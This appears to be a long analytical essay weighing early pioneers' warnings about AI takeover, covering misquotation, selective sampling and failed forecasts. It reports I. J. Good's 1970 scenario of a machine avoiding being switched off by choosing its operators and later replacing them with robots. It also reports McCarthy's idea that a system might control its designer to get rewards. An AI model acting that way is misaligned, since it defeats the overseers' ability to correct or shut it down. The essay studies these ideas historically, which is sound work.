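Good wrote about the danger more directly than Turing. In a 1959 research paper for IBM, he argued that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. He gave no odds on whether this would lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", but said it would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

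Good gave a fuller account in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

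The word "unquestionably" is too strong. The definition guarantees that the first machine can outdo human designers, but it doesn't guarantee that the improvements will keep coming at the same size. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale of ability, and each later machine manages only half the previous gain. The gains are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and however long the process runs they never add up to more than 20. More generally, if the first gain is *g* and each gain is *k* times the one before, the total can't exceed

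*g* ÷ (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's conclusion therefore depends on how quickly the work of designing better machines gets harder, and he did not know that.

Turing had raised a similar question in 1950 by comparing minds to atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds resemble the small pile, since an idea put into them produces less than one idea in reply, while a few minds produce whole theories. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" and left the question open. Good answered yes, with little more evidence than Turing had.

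The best-known line in Good's paper is that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out the proviso that follows, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The omission turns a conditional claim, whose condition is hard to meet, into a promise. A machine's advice on how to control it is useful only if the machine is already willing to give honest advice, so people would need some control before they could ask. Good didn't explain how they would get it, though he found it curious that the point was so seldom made outside science fiction.

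Writers who cite the paper as a warning also tend to leave out its opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1965 Good wanted people to build the machine soon. To help them, he spent much of the paper on how a brain might store meanings and how a machine could do the same. He also took the danger seriously. In a 1970 article he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and proposed founding an association to consider the matter. But a reader who knows only the phrase "intelligence explosion" could easily think that Good opposed building the machine, when he was enthusiastic about it but had a reservation.

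### What is Good's change of mind worth?

By 1998 Good had become much gloomier. The evidence is a short autobiographical note that he never published. The IEEE Computer Society had given him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, somewhat playfully, but did not read it out at the ceremony. After his death his assistant gave a copy to James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, and it is widely known only because Barrat quoted it in his 2013 book *Our Final Invention*.

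In the note, Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and says he wrote it during the Cold War. He now suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". He thinks international competition will make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compares people to lemmings.

There are reasons to take Good's reversal seriously. He had thought about the subject for about forty years and was contradicting the first sentence of his most famous paper on it, which people seldom do lightly. Others can also examine his reason, which is that countries that would each prefer to go slowly may still race if each fears that another will get there first.

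But the reason is about how governments behave, and Good was a statistician. He didn't say that he had found a flaw in his earlier reasoning about machines, or that a machine's behavior had alarmed him. His mention of the Cold War suggests another explanation. In 1965, with nuclear war a constant possibility, a dangerous machine that might rescue humanity could have looked like a good bet. By 1998 that threat had receded, so the same machine would have looked like a worse bet. If so, his estimate of the danger from machines may have changed less than his wording suggests.

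The note also uses the cautious word "suspects", and it appears in a playful autobiography, where a scientist would not normally set out a considered forecast. Good was in his eighties, which is no reason to dismiss him, but his last opinion was not necessarily his best. Anyone who counts the note as evidence should also count the 1965 sentence it corrects, because Good wrote both, and for most of the time between them he was on record as wanting the machine built.

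### Shannon, dogs and chess computers

Shannon's most popular line on AI combines two separate answers from an interview with the journalist Anthony Liversidge, published in *Omni* magazine in 1987. In the usual version, Shannon pictures a time when people "will be to robots what dogs are to humans" and immediately adds that he is rooting for the machines. In Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon*, a slightly different reprint of the *Omni* article, the two statements appear far apart and in the opposite order.

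Liversidge asked Shannon, who had a large collection of chess machines at home, whether he found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. "I am rooting for machines," Shannon replied, adding that he had always been on their side. His wife Betty said that some people got very angry when he said that. Shannon then said he didn't know whether machines would replace people, but that within a century or so they might do almost everything better.

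Shannon made the comparison to dogs later in the interview, when Liversidge asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily, and that he saw no limit to what machines could do. He could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". When Liversidge next asked about a robot President of the United States, Shannon answered "Could be!"

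Shannon was cheering for better chess computers, and for machines more generally, but joining his two answers together makes him look as if he were cheering for the subjugation of humanity. His comparison with dogs can be read in several ways, since dogs are well fed and much loved but have no say in what happens to them. He did not say which aspect of a dog's life he meant, though the question he was answering was about friendship. Butler had used the same comparison in 1863, writing that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

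TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* nonetheless presents the joined line in its headline as "a warning about superintelligent AI". But the article itself describes Shannon's comparison as "far from being a doomsday scenario" and as suggesting companionship and mutual respect. Readers who see only the headline will think Shannon was worried about AI.

Shannon stated his view of the danger directly two years later, when the science writer John Horgan asked him in November 1989 whether he worried about machines taking over some of our functions. According to Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, Shannon said that machines might solve many problems and reduce menial labour. He then brought up the larger possibility of machines taking over altogether, and said he was "not really worried" about it because "so long as we build them, they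 won't take over". He also thought it plausible that machines would be beyond humans in a few decades.

Sceptics could fairly quote this against the people who use the line about dogs, but the same standards apply to it. Shannon's reassurance is conditional, like Good's promise. It holds "so long as we build them", and in an intelligence explosion people stop building the machines. His remark therefore doesn't answer Good, and nothing in the interview suggests that he had Good's argument in mind. Shannon also liked machines so much that he might well have been relaxed about them even if they were dangerous, so his lack of worry is weak evidence that they are safe.

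### Prediction, worry and approval

Turing, Good and Shannon all expected machines to surpass people. Those who collect their quotations tend to present that expectation as alarm, but someone can expect this without fearing it, and even someone who fears it may still want to build the machines.

| Statement | Prediction | Worry | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's broadcast, 1951 | Machines might out-think people | Mild: the danger "can give us anxiety" | None stated |
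| Turing's lecture, 1951 | If thinking machines are built, they will at some stage take control | None stated | None stated |
| Good, 1959 | An explosion of machine ability | Extermination is one possible outcome | Utopia is the other |
| Good, 1965 | An intelligence explosion | Only in the proviso about docility | Strong: human survival depends on building the machine |
| Good, 1998 | Machines will take over | Strong: he suspects extinction | None |
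| Shannon, 1987 | Machines may do almost everything better within a century or so | None | Strong: he is "rooting for machines" |
| Shannon, 1989 | Machines may be beyond humans in a few decades | Denied, so long as people build them | Some: machines could reduce menial labour |

In his lecture, Turing said that machines would take control, but he expressed no worry about it. In his broadcast he did express worry, but he said only that machines might out-think people. Combining the two talks, as Proudfoot did for a quite different purpose, makes it seem that Turing predicted a takeover and said he was anxious about it. He may well have thought both, but he did not say both in either talk.

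The predictions are some evidence that very capable machines are possible, which many people who dismiss AI risk also accept. They do not show whether such machines would escape control, with catastrophic results. Shannon, for example, confidently predicted very capable machines but was not worried about them.

A warning about machines can be better evidence when it comes from someone who wants them built. An enthusiast may overestimate how fast machines will improve, but he has little reason to invent dangers. Good was an enthusiast in 1965, yet he made his promise conditional on the machine being docile. That short proviso may therefore be better evidence than the much gloomier note he wrote in 1998.

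## Are the quoted pioneers a fair sample?

Turing, Wiener and Good were three of the dozens of people who founded computing, cybernetics and AI. Writers who quote them rarely say what the others thought. If most founders shared their worry, it counts for much more than one person's worry would. It may count for very little if the writers sampled selectively, quoting these three because they worried and leaving out founders who disagreed or said nothing.

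### How a list of warnings is made

Muehlhauser's timeline was meant to record significant new ideas, up to 1993, about AI as a possible catastrophe. He deliberately left out writing that dealt only with whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. That is a sensible and honest rule for the history of an idea, but it selects for worry. None of the timeline's 13 dated entries contains an argument that people would keep control.

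The timeline also has fewer expert witnesses than entries. Four entries begin with a play, a novel or a story. Only three pioneers head entries: Turing, Good (who heads three) and John von Neumann, a mathematician who set out the basic design of the modern computer. In his 1949 passage, von Neumann wrote that automata above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive", but he expressed no fear of it there. Wiener, who did publish warnings, is missing from the timeline, which Muehlhauser calls incomplete.

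### What five worried founders prove

How much a list of worried founders proves depends on how the compiler chose the names. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. A listener thinks the coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how that person chose which flips to report.

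Each head is twice as likely from a coin that favours heads as from one that favours tails. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads, a probability of 89%. But if the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The odds are then 16 to 1 against the coin favouring heads, so the probability that it does is about 6%.

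The same reasoning applies to founders. Assume the same invented probabilities as earlier, so that a founder has a 0.6 chance of worrying if the risk is serious and a 0.4 chance if it is not. Each founder who worried then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 1.5, and each who considered the matter and did not worry divides them by 1.5. If a reader picks five founders at random, all five worried, and they reached their views separately, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, which raises an estimate of 10% to about 46%.

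Now suppose there were twenty founders and a compiler went through them looking for five worried ones to quote. We would expect about twelve to have worried if the risk is serious, and about eight if it is not. The compiler would find five with a probability above 99.9% in the first case and about 95% in the second. Learning only that at least five of the twenty worried therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, which leaves the estimate near 10.5%, even if the five quotations are exactly the same as in the random draw.

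A full count would be much more informative. If *w* founders out of *n* worried and the rest did not, the ratio is

1.5 to the power (2*w* − *n*)

because each founder who did not worry cancels one who did.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | An estimate of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Five founders drawn at random all worried | About 7.6 | 46% |
| At least five of twenty worried | About 1.05 | 10.5% |
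| Exactly eight of twenty worried | About 0.2 | 2% |
| Exactly twelve of twenty worried | About 5 | 36% |

If eight of twenty founders had worried about AI, they would make a much longer list than the one Critch and Russell give. But a reader who knew that the other twelve had considered the danger and dismissed it should become less concerned.

The length of a list of quotations can indicate how many more there are to find. In a comment below his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's belief should rise while a one-sided arguer keeps producing points, and drop sharply when the arguer stops, having evidently run out. People have been collecting early warnings about AI for well over a decade, and they still mostly quote Turing, Wiener and Good. This suggests that few others exist, although collectors also copy from one another.

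### What did the other founders think?

Nobody seems to have polled the founders in the 1950s or 1960s. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a survey called *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* in the early 1960s. But he surveyed arguments instead of people, and his main subject was whether machines could think.

The five speakers in the BBC's 1951 talks are a very small sample, but nobody chose them because of their worries. They included Turing, Hartree and Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first modern computers at Cambridge. Only Turing seems to have spoken of a danger from machines that outthink people.

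Burck (1964) gives a broader picture in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the business magazine *Fortune*. He describes three fears about computers: that they would cause mass unemployment, that they would become clever enough to reduce people to a humiliating inferior role, and that people would hand over important decisions to them. He reports the opinions of about ten researchers, and on his account none of them feared that machines would seize control.

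Samuel scoffed at the idea that a machine could have a will of its own. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, expected that machines would eventually do practically everything a brain can do. Minsky thought the coming era might be "dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". Burck called Newell, Simon and Minsky optimists and reported no worry from any of them.

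The people in Burck's article who did worry had the third fear. The psychologist Ulric Neisser worried that people would let machines with no human feelings make social and military decisions. If machines thought as people do, he said, there would be "no more reason to fear them than to fear men". David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had written in *Science* about the misuse of computers, added that military systems might react too fast for the people nominally in charge to decide anything.

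Burck wasn't trying to cover every founder, and he thought Johnson and Kobler had made a one-sided case. He didn't mention Wiener, whose warning had appeared in *Science* four years earlier. So his article may leave out worried founders, just as Muehlhauser's timeline leaves out unworried ones.

The nearest thing to a headcount is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who directed research in the field at Edinburgh, published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). One question asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

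The poll is unusually valuable because, according to Grace (2015) in *Michie and overoptimism*, it is three decades older than any other known survey about human-level AI. But AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, notes that Michie explained little about the method and did not make clear whether he ran the poll himself. He also didn't name the 67 scientists, so nobody can tell how many were pioneers.

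An even split shows much more worry than Burck found and much less than a list of quotations suggests. With the invented numbers, it isn't evidence either way, because the two halves cancel out. But if a computer scientist would worry with probability 0.5 when the risk is serious and 0.3 when it is not, an even split is what a serious risk would produce, so it would be evidence of one. The poll therefore can't settle much unless we know how readily computer scientists worry about dangers that aren't real.

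### Silence is not disagreement

Most founders never said publicly whether they feared machines taking control. Both sides rarely quote Wilkes or Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, an early automatic calculator. A founder may have said nothing because he thought the idea absurd, because it had never occurred to him, or because he was worried but had a reason to keep quiet.

Some researchers did have such a reason. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to reconstruct a meeting that Michie organised in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. Ten men, most of them AI researchers, discussed the social effects of their work. The dangers they listed included losing control of systems too complex to understand, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". They then signed a conclusion that proposed no action, on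 the grounds that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

Powell argues that they were disingenuous in saying that 1972 was too early, and that they were partly protecting their funding. The mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a government-backed report that criticised British AI research, and Michie's in particular. Michie had first planned a meeting about threats, and its title referred to the "social responsibility" of researchers. By the time it took place, the title referred to "social implications", and the agenda gave benefits as much room as dangers.

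John McCarthy shows how hard it can be to classify a founder, because his views in 1972 were mixed enough for both sceptics and worriers to quote him. He attended the meeting, and Powell corrects a published history that says he refused because it was too soon to speculate. McCarthy thought machines were unlikely to develop a human-like desire for power, since somebody would have to program it into them, and he expected people to devise adequate safeguards. But he also thought that a system that improved itself in ways nobody understood might be dangerous, and that if its designer built it to make him press a reward button, controlling him might be easier than pleasing him.

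Minsky is also hard to classify. Burck's 1964 *Fortune* article reported no worry from him, but Muehlhauser's timeline lists an afterword Minsky wrote twenty years later among works about machines whose goals fail to capture what people value. Anyone who had counted him as unworried based on the article would have had to revise the count.

To account for silence in the arithmetic, suppose that half of the worried founders said so and everyone else said nothing. A founder would then be silent with probability 0.7 if the risk is serious and 0.8 if it is not, a ratio of 0.875. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of safety than an openly stated lack of worry, which has a ratio of 0.67, but the evidence from fifteen silent founders would almost exactly cancel the evidence from five who voiced worry.

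If only one worried founder in ten spoke up, however, fifteen silences would count for much less. Combined with the five stated worries, they would give a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, enough to raise a 10% probability to 38%. The weight of the founders' silence therefore depends on how freely worried founders spoke. The Serbelloni meeting suggests that at least some were guarded, but its members were writing for the foundation that had paid for the meeting. Founders with less at stake may have been franker.

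### How many separate witnesses?

The calculation for five random founders assumed that they reached their views independently, without taking them from each other or from one source. Muehlhauser hoped that his timeline would help people judge how often others arrive at the worry independently. But he also observed that the ideas in it developed as they "passed from mind to mind", which means that some of these people took ideas from others.

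Good learned from Turing, his wartime colleague. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) begins with Turing's article on whether a computer could think. Good influenced others in turn. Powell reports that Good had been Michie's "best friend" at Bletchley Park, and that Michie chose Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine as reading for the Serbelloni meeting. In 1974 the writer Julius Lukasiewicz said that human survival "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is the opening sentence of that paper with "may" added. The timeline has a separate entry for Lukasiewicz.

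Turing and Wiener may both have got their worry from Butler. In 1863 Butler wrote that people were creating their own successors, and he recommended destroying every machine. Turing named Butler's *Erewhon* when he spoke of machines taking control, and Wiener, in his 1960 article, criticised people who dismissed Butler's prediction. These references don't prove that either man got the worry from Butler. Educated Englishmen of Turing's generation knew *Erewhon*, and a writer who has reached a conclusion on his own may still mention a famous predecessor.

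Philosophers disagree about whether a borrowed opinion counts as additional evidence. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good classmates. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the other. The cheat should go with the majority, unless he saw Chad copy from Beth. Barnett quotes the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who holds that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence".

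Jennifer Lackey argued against this view in 2013. Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. In either case, his agreement is a further reason to trust her answer. If he did neither, Lackey agrees that his opinion adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrational way of forming beliefs.

Barnett replies by asking whether someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's with certainty. If so, Chad's answer adds no evidence. But if Chad might have found a mistake and changed the answer, his agreement adds some, because it shows that he looked for a mistake and didn't find one.

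By this test, Good's worry adds something to Turing's. Knowing Turing did not make everyone worry, since Shannon had talked with him during the war and remained cheerful about machines. Good also checked Turing's work, as Lackey's careful Chad does, by examining Turing's passing remark about turning off the power. In a 1970 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good argued that a machine could avoid being turned off by recommending older men who did not fear for their jobs as its operators, and later replacing them with robots.

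But Good's worry adds less evidence than that of someone Turing hadn't influenced. Suppose there was a 50% chance that Good would worry because Turing did, and that otherwise he judged for himself. He would then worry with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.7 if it is not, a ratio of 1.14 instead of the 1.5 for an independent judgment. Together, the two men's worries would raise an estimate that the risk is serious from 10% to 16%, compared with 20% if they had judged independently.

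The judgments of people who have never met can also be dependent. Barnett describes millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they all apply without error. When they all judge a chicken to be male, an outsider should be 90% confident, the same as if only one of them had looked. Butler and Turing also shared a method, because both compared machines to a rival species that might overtake humanity. If this comparison is misleading, it misled them both. Wiener's main argument was about machines that pursue a badly specified purpose, not about rival species. So although he too cited Butler, his worry is more independent evidence than Good's.

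### What a few founders can still show

Selective sampling does not weaken the modest claim that the worry is respectable. Two or three competent founders who shared the worry are enough to support that claim, no matter how many of their colleagues never considered it.

Advocates can also cite *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* against sceptics. Yudkowsky says that people shouldn't ignore evidence they dislike just because someone selected it, especially if they already know the best evidence for their own side. He compares this to a trial, where the prosecution and the defence each present whatever helps them, so the court should end up seeing everything. Readers who know both sides' quotations are in a better position than readers who know only one side's. But neither side has a motive to mention the founders who said nothing about the risk, and they may be the majority.

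A bolder reply is that founders' views shouldn't be weighed by counting how many held them, because seeing a possibility before other people do is a sign of insight. This reply has some merit. Good recalled that when Turing wrote about thinking machines, most scientists were against the idea, relying on what Good called "biological induction". Presumably they reasoned that everything known to think was an animal. Someone who believes that a machine can't think has no reason to ask what a thinking machine would do, so his lack of worry is hardly evidence of safety.

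However, people see an early idea as insight only when it turns out to be right, and histories seldom list those who were first to have a bad one. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, also published this worry 88 years before Turing, so he would be a better witness than Turing if being first were a good sign of understanding machines.

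## What do the pioneers' wrong dates show?

Turing put no date on his claim that machines would take control, so it can't yet be checked as part of the track record that Goldman looked for in an expert. But Turing, Good and other founders also gave timelines, or forecasts of when machines would gain particular abilities, and most of those dates have passed. If they got the dates wrong, they may have been wrong about the danger too.

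### Turing was both too early and too late

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers to play the imitation game, his typed-conversation test, so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent ..." of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. He presented this as a conjecture. Jim Gray's 1999 list of research goals, *What Next?*, turned the figure into a pass mark of fooling judges 30% of the time. But *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure belongs to a prediction separate from the test itself. For the test, Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often with a machine as they were when a man was pretending to be a woman.

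In his May 1951 broadcast, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing again predicted that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine whose typed answers were "extremely difficult" to tell from a man's. If machines ever became cleverer than people, he said, it would almost certainly be within the next millennium.

Eight months later, in a BBC discussion in January 1952, Turing was more cautious, saying it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with "no questions barred". In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot uses this remark to argue that he never expected a machine to pass his test by about 2000. This reading fits his 1950 forecast, which was only about fooling some judges for five minutes. It is harder to reconcile with what he said in the 1951 broadcast, so he may have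 changed his mind.

Turing was right about the hardware. He had assumed a memory of about a billion binary digits, and *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) notes that ordinary PCs reached this size around the end of the century. The programs took longer than he predicted. When that paper appeared, the record-holding program had convinced 3 of 12 judges that it was human.

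GPT-4 easily passed Turing's mark in 2023, about 23 years later than he forecast. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that with the best instructions it convinced judges it was human in 49.7% of games. Each judge in those games talked to one partner, but in Turing's version the judge questions a person and a machine side by side, which is harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran that version in 1,023 five-minute games and first released the results in 2025. When they told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona the figure was 36%, still above Turing's mark.

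Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human* also reports 15-minute games in which judges picked the newer GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time. A machine that wins more than half its games has stood some chance, and GPT-5 did so about 26 years before Turing's hundred years were up, so on its plain wording his 1952 forecast was too late. His defenders could reply that he had a tougher test in mind. In the five-minute games, judges made small talk 61% of the time, and the most accurate judges were those who typed something strange or used known tricks for confusing a chatbot.

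None of this settles how intelligent the machines are. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23% in the five-minute games, so Turing's 30% was a low bar. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that he doesn't think this is the kind of intelligence Turing was imagining.

Turing underestimated how large the successful programs would be. Judges picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human 56% of the time. The model consists of 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at the usual 16 binary digits each take up about 6,500 times the memory Turing allowed. A smaller program might do as well, but probably not one thousands of times smaller. Turing understood the method much better. He proposed building a "child machine" and teaching it, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*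 (2025) credits his paper with broadly anticipating the way computers now process language.

### Good, Simon and Minsky were too early

Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context. Good gave the most dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, at a cost of roughly $500 million. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

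No machine yet fits Good's definition, which requires it to far surpass every person at every intellectual activity. Today's models are far better than most people at some intellectual work but worse than a competent researcher at other work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

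Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years for Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In another famous forecast, Simon said machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment.

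That doubt seems too generous to Simon. Comparative advantage is about which jobs are worth leaving to people, and people can have one even if machines do every job better. His qualification therefore limits his forecast about employment but not his mistaken claim about what machines would be able to do.

In 1961, Minsky said only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. He died in 2016, before that had happened. In 1967, he wrote more boldly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

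| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: judges wrong at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Reached by 2023 |
| Turing, 1951: machines cleverer than people | Within the next millennium, if at all | Still open |
| Turing, 1952: some chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Arguably reached by 2026 |
| Good, 1962: machines set off an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
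| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Not reached by late 2026 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer as world chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960: machines able to do any human work | 1980 | Not reached by late 2026 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Missed |

### Did Minsky say "three to eight years"?

The most embarrassing forecast of the period is attributed to Minsky, who disowned it. In 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Within months of starting to educate itself, it would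 reach genius level, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and asked for 15 years.

Minsky rejected the quotation as soon as he saw it in print. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI, in which Pamela McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations attributed to him and Daniel Crevier reports that he "vehemently denied" making the forecast. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

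The timing of Minsky's denial supports him. He made it in 1970, before the forecast had failed, so he wasn't trying to escape a failed prediction. His later account of his views is less convincing. He recalled having agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could find no evidence of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981. In 1967 Minsky had given a much more confident estimate, "within a generation". He probably didn't say three to eight years, but he did expect machines to match people fairly soon.

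The same article also contains a line that suits the other side. Darrach quotes Minsky as saying, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The remark comes several pages after the forecast, in a discussion of computers that run a country's economy or nuclear defences. Muehlhauser doesn't mention a specific denial of it, but like the forecast, it rests on Darrach's word. A sceptic might quote the forecast to make Minsky look foolish, and a campaigner might quote the pets remark to make him look worried, but neither quotation is safe to use without saying that Minsky disputed the article.

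### Were the famous forecasts typical?

The rash forecasts are a selected sample too, because accounts of foolish optimism about AI rarely include more cautious forecasts such as J. C. R. Licklider's. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that people and computers would work in partnership before machines could do much thinking alone. He cited an estimate that this period would last about 15 years, but added that it "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but also that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions imply.

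The 1972 poll that Michie published also asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first group was wrong, but the 42% who chose dates after 2022 now seem to have guessed well. So the typical computer scientist of 1972 was much less hasty than Simon or Good.

Studies of forecasts have their own sampling problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the AI predictions in a widely used collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A collection like this contains fewer independent opinions than its length suggests.

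*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises an earlier study by Armstrong and Sotala, which found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely and did not converge over time. Experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared the 1955 Dartmouth proposal with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field in the 1960s. They concluded that the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure available at the time, yet they found the scientists wildly inaccurate and Dreyfus very prescient. A reader in 1965 who trusted the best credentials would have been badly misled about how hard it was to build AI.

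But these findings are about dates. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish timelines from scenarios, which are claims about what would follow if certain conditions held, and they warn that different types of prediction perform very differently. One of their case studies is a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AI systems would tend to develop dangerous behaviours. They judged his argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. The same is true of Good's intelligence explosion.

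### When a wrong date damages a conditional claim

Suppose an engineer says in 1950 that a town will build a dam by 1960, and that if the dam ever breaks, the valley will flood. The town builds it in 1985. The engineer's mistake about the date is almost no evidence against his warning, because the date depended on local politics and the warning on the shape of the valley.

Some of the pioneers' dates and warnings rested on the same assumption. In 1965, Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Three years earlier he had reasoned that getting from the mind of a lizard to that of a human baby would multiply the expense many times, but that getting from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. His assumption that this last step was small made his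 dates early, because it left little work to do after the first success, and it also made the intelligence explosion look inevitable. If the assumption is false, both his dates and his warning about an explosion are less credible.

Recent experience gives some reason to doubt Good's view. GPT-4 could pass for a person about half the time in 2023. AI companies have since spent far more than double what GPT-4 cost, and Epoch AI still found no model that did its staff's work to its standard, so the last stage of progress has been harder than Good expected. An intelligence explosion could still begin once machines are better at AI research than people are.

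The wrong dates cast less doubt on Turing's claims about control. He said in 1951 that machines would not take long to outstrip people once machine thinking had started, and someone who underestimates the difficulty of the early steps may well underestimate the later ones. But his claim that machines would take control "at some stage" doesn't depend on the process being quick. Wiener's warning about badly specified purposes doesn't depend on any forecast of progress.

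Overestimating machines can also make people worry too little, because someone who thinks a thinking machine is easy to build may also think it is easy to control. Simon's dates were at least as premature as Good's, but Burck reported no worry from him about machines taking over. So the optimists whom sceptics favour named dates that were too early, just as those who gave warnings did.

The invented numbers from earlier can show how much a wrong date should matter. In that example, a pioneer had a 0.6 chance of worrying if the risk is serious and a 0.4 chance if it is not. Suppose the 0.4 is an average of two equally likely cases. If the pioneer overrates machines, he has a 0.6 chance of worrying even when the risk is not serious. If his judgment is sound, that chance is only 0.2.

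Now the pioneer names a date that turns out to be too early. If someone who overrates machines does this 90% of the time and a sound judge does it 50% of the time, the chance that he overrates machines rises from 50% to 64%. His chance of a false alarm rises from 40% to about 46%, so the likelihood ratio of his worry falls from 1.5 to 1.3. A reader who started at 10% should now go up to 13% instead of 14%. Three unrelated misses would lower that figure to 11%. Good's misses count for less than three unrelated ones because his later dates revised a single guess.

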